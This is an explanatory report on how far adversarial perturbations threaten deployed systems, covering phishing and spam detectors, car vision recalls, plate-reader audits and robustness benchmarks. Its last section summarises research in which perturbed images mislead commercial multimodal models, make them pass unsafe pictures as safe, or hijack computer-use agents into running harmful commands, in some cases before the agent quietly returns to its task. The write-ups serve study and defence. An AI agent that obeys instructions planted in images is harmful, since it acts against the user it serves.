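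Crude pages can still deceive people. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people some of the pages that had got past the same kind of detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised the worst of those they saw. But some of the better ones fooled most participants, including IT experts. A phisher who can already make such pages has less to gain from an invisible perturbation.

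*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that phishers can leave the logo off a page, which gives a detector that depends on logos no brand to check the page against. One phisher wrote Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface.

*Visual obfuscation*, from the security vendor Push Security, comes closest to reporting imperceptible changes in real attacks. It describes phishing kits that automatically vary a page's layout, logos and colours, and lists a colour shift too small for a person to notice among the effective changes. If phishers use such shifts, they use imperceptible perturbations in the broad sense. However, Push Security gives no measured cases, and a kit that varies colours at random does not compute a perturbation against a network. Small random changes can defeat software that looks for a near-exact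 match, but they are a poor way to fool a classifier.

### Invisible changes made by hand

A second case study in Apruzzese and colleagues concerns a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past machine-learning detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gives the rules. There were ten pages and seven models, and entrants could change a page's source code only if the page still looked the same in a browser. An entrant earned a point each time a model rated a page's probability of being phishing below 0.1, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team that had sent fewer queries.

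Both the winning team and the third-placed team relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of computed attacks. Although the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, the third-placed team was the first of the leading teams to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, as most research does, leaves out the attacker's time.

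The contest also shows that an expert can make invisible changes to a web page by hand, without computing them. Much of a page's source code never appears on the screen, so a visitor would have seen no difference between the original and altered pages. A photograph has no such hidden part, so an attacker who wants to change it invisibly has to spread tiny changes across pixels that people can see.

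People may miss a visible change if they have to scroll down to see it. The 2024 user study added the same image to the bottom of several phishing pages. Participants recognised 58% of the short pages as phishing, but only 27% of the long ones, where the image was out of view until they scrolled. The long pages imitated two companies and the short ones thirteen, so part of the gap may come from the choice of companies.

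### Why a spammer learns little from Facebook

Facebook's spam detector, the remaining case study, has four layers. The upper layers, not all of which use machine learning, stop bulk attacks, including the long series of test messages that a black-box attack needs. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few messages reach. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the system combines evidence from several layers and does not respond immediately. A spammer whose account is removed a day later therefore can't tell which message led to the removal or whether a neural network was involved.

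This removes the feedback that query-based attacks depend on. It does not protect against a perturbation that was computed on a different model and transfers, but that perturbation would still have to get past the other layers.

The cost of computing a perturbation is probably a minor obstacle for attackers. Konstantin Berlin, head of the artificial-intelligence group at the security company Sophos, wrote that the optimisation "is not the expensive part". In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. Cheaper computation would therefore help criminals less than one might expect from the research literature.

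### What the incident catalogues contain

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They completed this work in 2022, so it doesn't cover incidents added since. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 entries up to December 2024, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

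Attacks by researchers on real products are much easier to find than criminal ones. Examples include Tencent's and McAfee's work on Teslas and a 2016 attack on Google's phishing filter. Counting these demonstrations as crimes would overstate how common the danger is.

Later papers often repeat the 2022 finding without making a new search for evidence. For instance, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues and applies the finding to software that watches networks for intruders.

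### What practitioners report about access

Surveys can show how many companies would be exposed if someone attempted an attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through social media, professional forums and personal contacts. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. Just over half had models in production.

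The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack. In what they call evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. The other kinds tamper with training data, plant hidden triggers, copy a model, or extract information about the data that trained it. Each kind's assumptions fitted at least some companies, but the academic attacks often assumed more access than companies gave.

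White-box evasion was possible for only 4.1% of the participants' models, because outsiders could rarely obtain the parameters. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6%. The survey also asked how many queries in total an outsider could make while a model was available.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
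| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Of the 11 black-box attacks in the literature review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Among the query ranges that participants reported, only the highest was less common. The researchers therefore recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

The mismatch matters less than it appears. A company that allows unlimited queries is exposed to every attack in the review. Adding up the rows shows that an attack that needs 1,000 queries could reach about 24% of the models and one that needs 100 about 29%, so cutting the queries tenfold adds only five percentage points. An attack that needs 100,000 queries could still reach about 17%. The larger gain would come from attacks that need only a handful of queries, or none, because they transfer from another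 model.

Attacks may also transfer more easily than the 4.1% figure for white-box attacks implies. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) took a model that somebody else had trained and adapted it to their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and compute perturbations on a model closely related to the target. The survey did not test whether such perturbations would work.

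Most of these models probably differed from those that imperceptible-perturbation research concentrates on. Over half of the participants said that each input to their model had between 10 and 1,000 values, far fewer than a colour photograph. By the weighted-sum calculation near the beginning, a designed perturbation of an input with 100 values would do only ten times as much damage as random changes, compared with about 500 times for the photograph. Real models are not simple sums, but tiny changes tend to add up to less when there are fewer of them.

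The answers describe what participants believed about a single project of their choice. They also concern access, which is necessary for an attack but doesn't show that one happened. The researchers estimated the sampling error at about six percentage points, which doesn't account for any difference between people who volunteer for such a survey and those who don't.

### Whether anyone would recognise an attack

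An earlier survey by a group that included Grosse recorded cases of evasion in practice, although Grosse and colleagues describe the number of AI security incidents it found as small. Evasion can mean blurring a logo as well as computing a perturbation, so these reports don't show which technique the attackers used. They do show that some practitioners have encountered altered inputs.

Few practitioners would have known what to look for. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* reviews earlier surveys, including one from 2020 in which only five of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. In another, from 2022, 28.7% of practitioners reported some knowledge of it. The title of a 2021 study quotes a participant who had never thought about securing machine-learning systems.

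The 2023 questionnaire asked people who build these systems how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers centered around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Grosse and colleagues thought this pattern uninformative and left the question out of their analysis. The participants could not usefully estimate how many attacks they were missing.

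*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025 and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Four policies accepted reports of adversarial examples and one excluded them, whereas 14 mentioned prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text changes what a language model does. These figures suggest that adversarial examples rank low among vendors' concerns. They cover flaws that researchers might report, so they are not direct evidence of whether companies conceal attacks.

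### How much silence can prove

An empty record limits the number of attacks only if some of them would have entered it. Suppose that each successful imperceptible attack has a probability q of being recognised, disclosed and catalogued. If the attacks are independent and none appears in the record, the usual 95% upper limit on the number that took place is about

3 / q

The limit is six if half of all such attacks would come to light, and 300 if only one in a hundred would. Nobody knows the actual fraction, q, and it surely varies by kind of target.

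Phishing is likely to be discovered even when the attacker has invisibly altered a logo, because customers can still notice missing money. The page also remains available for study until somebody removes it. The technique is harder to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted, so an analyst who finds another missed page has little reason to suspect a computed pattern. The analyst could look for one by comparing the page's logo with the brand's original, pixel by pixel. The researchers call for forensic methods of this kind and concede, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients", though nobody can yet prove it.

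Records that depend on human reports over-represent attacks that look suspicious. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, analysed messages that had passed every automated defence at five companies over ten months. The researchers knew about these messages only because recipients had reported them, so the study would have missed any message that raised no suspicion. The AI Incident Database has a similar bias because it relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, and news outlets rarely cover an image that gets past a spam filter.

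Attacks on surveillance systems leave even less evidence. If a plate reader misses a car, there is no victim to report it. A government that could hide its vehicles from another country's image-recognition software would also have good reason to keep that secret, so the public record is almost no guide to military or intelligence use.

The collections of attackers' own files deserve more weight than the catalogues because they do not depend on a victim recognising the technique. Both the promotional pictures and the phishing pages contained alterations that anyone could see. This is good evidence that ordinary criminals got past image-based detectors without imperceptible perturbations, as Gilmer and colleagues had predicted, though it does not rule out that some criminals have used them.

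Both collections also predate AI coding assistants that could write a complete attack, as they did for the printed plate border. Spammers posted the pictures in 2018, and phishers made the pages in 2022. If lack of skill kept criminals from using such attacks, those files are a poor guide to 2026. But if criminals made crude changes because those worked well enough, better tools would give them little reason to switch until the filters improved.

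## Failures of deployed vision systems with no attacker

Vision systems in cars and roadside cameras also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Gilmer and colleagues argued that companies should worry about these ordinary errors before small perturbations, and people often say that ordinary errors have done more harm than attacks. American regulators and police forces have published records since 2025 that can be used to check this claim.

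The perception errors in those records are the fair comparison, because imperceptible perturbations cause errors of that kind. A car makes a perception error when it misses something in front of it or detects something that is not there. Other failures are planning errors, in which the car detects the situation correctly but chooses the wrong action. With a driver-assistance system, the driver may also be looking at a phone instead of the road.

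### Road-safety investigations and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigates suspected defects and keeps recall records. The table shows its counts for five recent cases. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes while a driver supervises. Waymo runs driverless taxis. The vehicle counts include every car with the software concerned, whether or not it ever failed, and many Teslas appear in more than one row.

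| Case | Vehicles | Recorded harm | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 death, 1 injury | Perception (investigation open) |
| Tesla FSD breaking traffic laws | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, 14 crashes, 23 injuries | Not established when the case opened |
| Tesla braking for no visible reason | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports, no crashes | Probably perception |
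| Tesla Smart Summon (parking by phone) | 2,585,000 | 159 incidents, 97 crashes, no injuries | Perception and inattentive users |
| Waymo taxis passing school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Planning |

The poor-visibility case is the most serious failure of perception. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone, so it added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that software failed to detect glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In crashes revealed by Tesla's answers to the agency, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected the outcome in three of the nine cases. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because gaps in Tesla's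 data made them hard to identify.

In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) moved the case to a more detailed stage and widened it to 3.2 million vehicles, but it has not yet found a defect. In its most recent letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common conditions and asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

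The unexpected braking was far more frequent and did much less damage. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. For comparison, the phantom pedestrian that researchers projected onto a road slowed a Model X by 4 mph. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) links some of the pattern to the removal of radar but does not determine the cause. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and the regulator counted only three incidents in the first half of 2026. It closed the case in June because it saw little danger, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

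The cause is harder to assign in the traffic-law case. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. A car that stops and then drives on may have misread the signal, or read it correctly and decided badly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that the agency was examining both possibilities. According to EVMagz, reported violations had increased by December 2025 from when the case opened.

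Tesla's Summon feature moves a car slowly through a car park while its owner watches on a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) attributes most of the collisions to the system or user failing to detect nearby gates, parked cars and short posts. The app did not show users the car's full surroundings. In two crashes, snow covered the forward cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the users did not stop the car even though their screens showed the obstructed view. Incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of sessions, and Tesla issued six software updates.

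Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses mainly because of a planning problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings on its own.

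Waymo had corrected that software by mid-November, but in January 2026 one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin because of a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

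Two further Waymo recalls followed. One covered 3,791 vehicles after a driverless car failed to stop for a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the car might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. This is again a planning error. NHTSA (2026) recorded the other recall in June, for 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed motorway construction zone.

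The case with the most deaths is one in which investigators mainly blamed a driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* concerns two collisions in 2024, in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact. NTSB gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as a driver who relied too heavily on the system and failed to respond because of alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. The driver was also travelling about 27 mph over the limit, which Ford's software allowed. We cannot tell from the probable-cause finding whether the cars detected the vehicles ahead.

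These records contain four deaths, and the 2022 search of public incident reports described earlier found none caused by an adversarial example. The claim about ordinary errors therefore holds for recorded harm on the road. But far fewer of the incidents clearly involve vision than the totals suggest. Those that do are the nine poor-visibility crashes, one of them fatal, some of the low-speed bumps in car parks, and many cases of needless braking. The records also give no crash rate per mile, so they cannot show whether these systems crash more often than human drivers.

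### What the plate-reader audits measured

The press has widely reported two error rates for number-plate readers, neither of which measures how often a camera misreads a plate. One is that 32% of stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles were false, and the other is that cameras in Roseville, California, read only 29% of plates correctly. Jalopnik gave both in its article on the wrapped Toyota and attributed them to Flock.

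The Los Angeles figure goes back to Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which examined alerts from August and September 2025. The police call their watch list a "hot list". In 161 cases officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly and then found that the car was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. The inspector general did not turn these numbers into an error rate. Futurism did, in a passage that Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes:

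161 / (161 + 337) = 32.3%

All 161 alerts were therefore correct readings of plates that should no longer have been on the list. The inspector general attributed them to slow record-keeping, for instance when police recover a car and nobody removes its plate. The calculation also leaves out thousands of alerts, including 4,575 that officers confirmed as accurate matches but recorded no action for. The outcomes came from cameras that Axon, another supplier, had installed inside police cars, but Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed the 32.3% to Flock's cameras.

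The inspector general noted that misreadings occur in Los Angeles, but the review does not count them. The department's cameras made 210,568,103 readings in those two months, so even a very low error rate would produce many misreadings.

The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. The camera had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and read it correctly in the other 416. The 71% is a share of alerts, and almost none of the plates that pass a camera trigger an alert.

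A fairly accurate plate reader can produce mostly false alerts because wanted cars are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million cars pass a camera and 50 of them are on the hot list. Suppose also that the camera reads 93% of plates correctly, which is the accuracy Flock claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). It will recognise about 46 of the wanted cars and misread about 70,000 plates. If one misreading in 600 matches a plate on the list, the camera will produce about 117 false alerts, so more than 70% of all alerts will be wrong, as in Roseville.

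Flock claims that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions, Techdirt reports. If errors in different characters were independent, a camera with 96% accuracy per character would read all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). In practice, errors probably cluster in bad pictures, which would raise the share of plates read perfectly. These figures do not show that the cameras were that accurate in Roseville, where Flock blamed an atypical camera setup, according to TechSpot.

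Some false alerts result from a system's settings rather than software errors. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an explanation of a case in which the police wanted the plate 34 DTM and the camera flagged 34 10 DTM. Flock had set the system to report partial matches because police sometimes have only part of a plate.

What happens after a misreading depends on the officers. Roseville's police say that they check the picture, contact the agency that listed the car and confirm the plate by eye, and that no misreading led to a stop. But in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

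The Institute for Justice found at least 27 wrongful stops and similar incidents involving license plate readers since 2018, and it has since added more to its list. It attributes about a third of them to machine errors, some caused by dirt, plate holders or characters that look alike. The others happened because people entered the wrong plate or misinterpreted the system's output. The institute represents residents who are suing over the cameras, and it relied on news reports and court records, so its list is neither neutral nor complete. Still, it documents harm to innocent people, whereas the patterns designed to defeat plate readers have so far only been demonstrated.

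### Measuring natural fragility

Crash reports and audits count failures, but they seldom show how often the same conditions caused no trouble. Researchers measure fragility more directly by damaging ordinary pictures in a controlled way. The best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took the ImageNet test pictures and applied 15 kinds of damage that were not chosen to fool any particular network, including blur, noise, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

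Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, the classifier from the ostrich demonstration. For one kind of damage c,

CE(c) = (sum of the network's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same levels)

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds of damage, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, scored about 77. It labelled roughly 76% of clean pictures correctly but only 39% of damaged ones. By 2023 Meta's DINOv2 scored about 28, so larger models trained on more varied pictures have become much less fragile to this kind of damage.

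Older networks also struggled with objects in unusual poses. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested this by turning 3D models of familiar objects, such as school buses and fire engines, in every direction. Networks that recognised the objects in their usual positions misclassified them in about 97% of all poses. Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception v3 also fooled two other ImageNet classifiers, and about three-quarters fooled the detector YOLOv3. Natural failures can thus transfer between models far more reliably than faint computed perturbations do.

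Specialised systems can still be fragile in 2026. Programs that detect blended passport photographs, for example, proved fragile when the photographs were printed and scanned. Fog added by software only imitates real fog, so good scores on such tests do not guarantee that a car's vision system will work in real fog.

Natural and designed errors have a mathematical connection, which Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues worked out in 2019. Add random noise of strength σ to every value in a picture, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error lies at a straight-line distance of

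d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and a share of 1% gives −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. For the 299-pixel picture used earlier, the noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 52. The nearest error is therefore more than 200 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is, and reaching it with an evenly spread change would alter each value by about a tenth of a brightness step. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers came fairly close to this relationship.

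A network that makes even rare mistakes in noise should therefore be expected to have adversarial examples too. Reducing ordinary errors does little to move those examples farther away. If the error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance d only rises from 0.23 to 0.48. A company could make its cameras ten thousand times more reliable in noise, greatly benefiting its customers, and still make the task only slightly harder for an attacker who can edit the file.

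### Random failures and chosen ones

Ordinary errors have more chances to occur than attacks do. In an invented example, cars pass unaltered road signs ten million times and misread one in 1,000, which produces 10,000 errors. An attacker alters ten other signs, cars pass each of them 1,000 times, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, which produces 1,000 errors.

Ordinary errors: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000

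Errors from the attack: 10 × 1,000 × 10% = 1,000

By this count, an attacker would have to alter a hundred signs to cause as many errors as ordinary failures do. A safety team trying to reduce misread signs would work on the ordinary errors first.

But the number of errors is a poor guide to harm when somebody chooses where they happen. Most random misreadings occur where the road is clear, or where a driver notices and corrects the car. If one in 10,000 leads to a crash, the 10,000 ordinary errors in the example cause one crash. An attacker can pick a junction with poor sight lines at a busy time of day. If one error in 100 leads to a crash there, the attack's 1,000 errors cause ten crashes.

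An attack also concentrates errors in one place. In the example, 1,000 passes produce one error on average at an ordinary sign and 100 at an attacked one. The errors may cluster in time, too. Suppose 100 cars with the same software reach a sign within an hour. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, it is practically impossible for ten of them to fail. But if an attack works only in certain light, which occurs in one hour out of ten, its average success rate is still 10%, yet all 100 cars fail if they arrive during that hour.

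The tests on production cars suggest that attacks can be all or nothing in this way, because each pattern hid a sign from a given car either in every run or in none. If every passing car were the vulnerable model, an attacker with a pattern that always worked would cause 10,000 errors with the ten signs in the example, as many as all the ordinary passes cause. If only one car in 20 were that model, the number would fall to 500.

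Ordinary failures can also be concentrated. Several of the FSD incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and one software release put the school-bus fault in all 3,067 Waymo vehicles at once. Anyone who knew of such a fault could exploit it without computing a pattern, much as in the test-set attack. But when engineers fix an ordinary fault, no opponent adapts to the fix. Tesla took action at the Joppa junction, and Waymo replaced its faulty software in under two weeks once it began the update. An attacker whose method stops working can look for another, so a falling count of ordinary errors is weak evidence of how safe a system is from deliberate ones.

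Simple averages therefore understate the danger from any attack, including a bag over the sign. Invisibility adds to the danger by letting an attack stay in place longer. 1,000 cars might pass an obvious sticker before a road crew removes it after a day, while 30,000 might pass a pattern that nobody notices for a month. The attacker benefits only if the faint pattern still works, but the fainter stop signs in the *ShapeShifter* tests were much less effective than the bold ones.

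## Small perturbations against deployed image-reading AI models and image generators

Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot controls every pixel of the file, and the software reads that file directly, usually after resizing it. The standard ε rules therefore fit this situation much better than an attack on a stop sign, where the attacker cannot control the camera, the distance or the light. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example of a system that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, but many more systems now accept pictures from strangers. Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, describe photographs, judge whether images are safe to publish and operate computers by looking at screenshots.

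The attacker may also need the picture to look normal to people. Somebody who posts a forbidden picture wants viewers to like it, and the spammers on Chinese forums had to degrade their own advertisements with noise and blur. Still, a person who supplies the file can usually choose a different picture or alter it visibly, so small-perturbation attacks don't fit this situation exactly.

### Pictures that commercial models misdescribe

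In a typical multimodal model, an encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a language model reads those numbers along with the user's text. Companies keep their best encoders secret. But anyone can download CLIP, a family of models that give a picture and a matching caption similar lists of numbers. An attacker can therefore take a source picture x and a target picture t, and look for the perturbation δ that maximises

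average of cos( F(x + δ), F(t) ) over several open encoders F, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The open encoders represent the altered picture much as they represent the target. The attack's success on the commercial model depends on how similarly it and the open encoders represent pictures.

Early attempts mostly failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and carried little recognisable detail. They changed the method so that parts of the altered picture carried details of the target picture. They then had the commercial model describe both pictures, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.3 counted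 as a success. The table gives the results for 100 pictures.

| ε | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The researchers also labelled each target with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how often the model's description matched all of them. At 16/255, the description matched every keyword for 13% of pictures with GPT-4o, 11% with Gemini and 3% with Claude. The attack usually moved the description towards the target without reproducing the whole scene.

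Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, raised the threshold to 0.5 and tested ten newer commercial models with 1,000 source pictures. They computed the perturbations on three CLIP models without querying the commercial ones, which took about four minutes per picture on a single consumer graphics card. At 16/255 the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 62.3% for MiMo V2.5, the most resistant of the ten. The best comparable rate in the 2016 attack on Clarifai was 18%.

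The older attack by Li and colleagues averaged 36.2% on the same ten models, down from 95%. Both the models and the threshold had changed, so the drop does not measure how much resistance the companies had added.

Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably protect it. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had seen similar results with earlier reasoning models, and suggested that this happens because the models reason in text, after the encoder has misread the picture.

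*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, published in October 2026, reports even higher success rates. Its attack uses a model's answers to find the parts of a picture the model relies on, then concentrates the changes there. One version uses an open model's answers and never queries the target, while the other uses the target's own answers. The highest success rate it reports across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 97%.

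### How faint these changes are

That paper measures visibility by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, instead of ε:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale where the full range is 1. The perturbations kept PSNR above 30 decibels, so r was below 0.032, or about eight brightness steps out of 255. For the perturbations that Nie and colleagues made at 16/255, r was about 11 steps.

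Changes of this size are often visible, as the viewing tests described earlier found. When Nie and colleagues tried smaller limits on six models, average success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The evidence at 4/255, where few people notice the change, comes from the older attack, which worked on about a quarter of pictures with GPT-4o and almost none with Claude.

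So the strongest results come from changes that a careful viewer might notice. That may be enough for an attacker, since someone scrolling through a feed has no original to compare and may mistake slight mottling for poor compression.

### Unsafe pictures that pass as safe

Because a wrong caption does little damage by itself, Nie and colleagues also asked models whether pictures contained sexual, violent, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered unsafe pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models' explanations often described something harmless, such as a decorated kitchen instead of a violent scene.

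This is the strongest evidence so far that small perturbations could defeat something people use, but the test covered only the models. A social network can also use the account's history, complaints from users and copies of pictures it has already banned, much as Facebook's spam detector combines several layers of evidence.

The unaltered pictures also did rather well. GPT-5.5 missed 23.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 34.3%, so an attacker who submitted ordinary unsafe pictures one after another would get one through after about

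1 / 0.237 ≈ 4.2 attempts with GPT-5.5, or 1 / 0.343 ≈ 2.9 with Claude Opus 4.8.

At those rates, a spammer with a large stock of pornography has little need for a perturbation. It would be far more useful to someone who wants to publish intimate pictures of a particular person and so cannot substitute other pictures.

### Images that give orders to an agent

An attack can do more harm when the model acts on what it sees. A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, then decides what to click, type or run. An attacker who can place one image on the screen, such as in an advertisement or a social media post, might be able to take over the agent.

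In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents built on Meta's open Llama models. They perturbed an image that filled about a seventh of the screen, as desktop wallpaper or in a post, until the model produced a complete harmful program. One program exhausted the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website.

A patch computed for a single user request and screenshot always worked on that pair. It worked between 31% and 100% of the time with other requests on the same screenshot, depending on the case, and never on other screenshots. Patches computed on 12 user requests and 12 screenshots together worked on new combinations at least 75% of the time. Replacing the software that labels buttons and text on the screen lowered success to between 24% and 98%. A patch computed on three Llama models worked on all three more than 90% of the time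 but failed on a fourth model from the same family.

The attackers' different aims probably explain that failure and the success of the attacks that made models misdescribe pictures. Many encoders represent a kitchen in similar ways, so a perturbation that makes one encoder represent a picture as a kitchen may have the same effect on another. To produce a harmful program, the model has to output it word for word in a format that the agent's software accepts, and whether it does so depends much more on the particular language model.

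Aichberger and colleagues argue that even an attack that succeeds one time in a million could compromise hundreds of systems if agents had hundreds of millions of users. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if enough of those agents run a model for which the attacker computed the patch. Agents built on popular open models are therefore the most likely targets.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the attack through to its effect on the computer. They placed patches on web pages they controlled and gave five open models harmless tasks that involved visiting those pages. They designed the patches to make the agent copy private files, change settings or stop services, and recorded how far each attack got across 600 cases.

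| Stage reached | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's command | 507 | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted it as an action | 282 | 47.0% |
| The intended change to the computer took place | 122 | 20.3% |

Measuring only the model's output would have overstated the danger about fourfold. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, wrote the command every time but never carried out the attack, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Qwen3.5-4B completed the attack in 55.8% of cases. Some agents ran the harmful command and then returned to their user's task, so the user might not have noticed.

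The researchers had full access to each model, and each patch worked only in its original position. In a separate check, a patch produced the command in 11 of 12 trials there and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. The researchers allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, twice the largest limit in the captioning tests, so the patches were not imperceptible by the usual standards.

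Robots that plan with multimodal models face a related attack. *ADVEDM* (2025) changes a model's perception of a chosen object but not of the rest of the scene. When its perturbations were transferred to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, success was roughly 20% lower for one version of the method and 30% lower for the other than when attackers knew part of the model. That test used 100 ordinary photographs supplied as files, so it did not show whether the perturbations would work through a robot's camera.

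### Writing the instruction in words

An attacker can also just write instructions in an image, because multimodal models often fail to distinguish text in an image from their user's instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the model is processing the image for someone other than the attacker.

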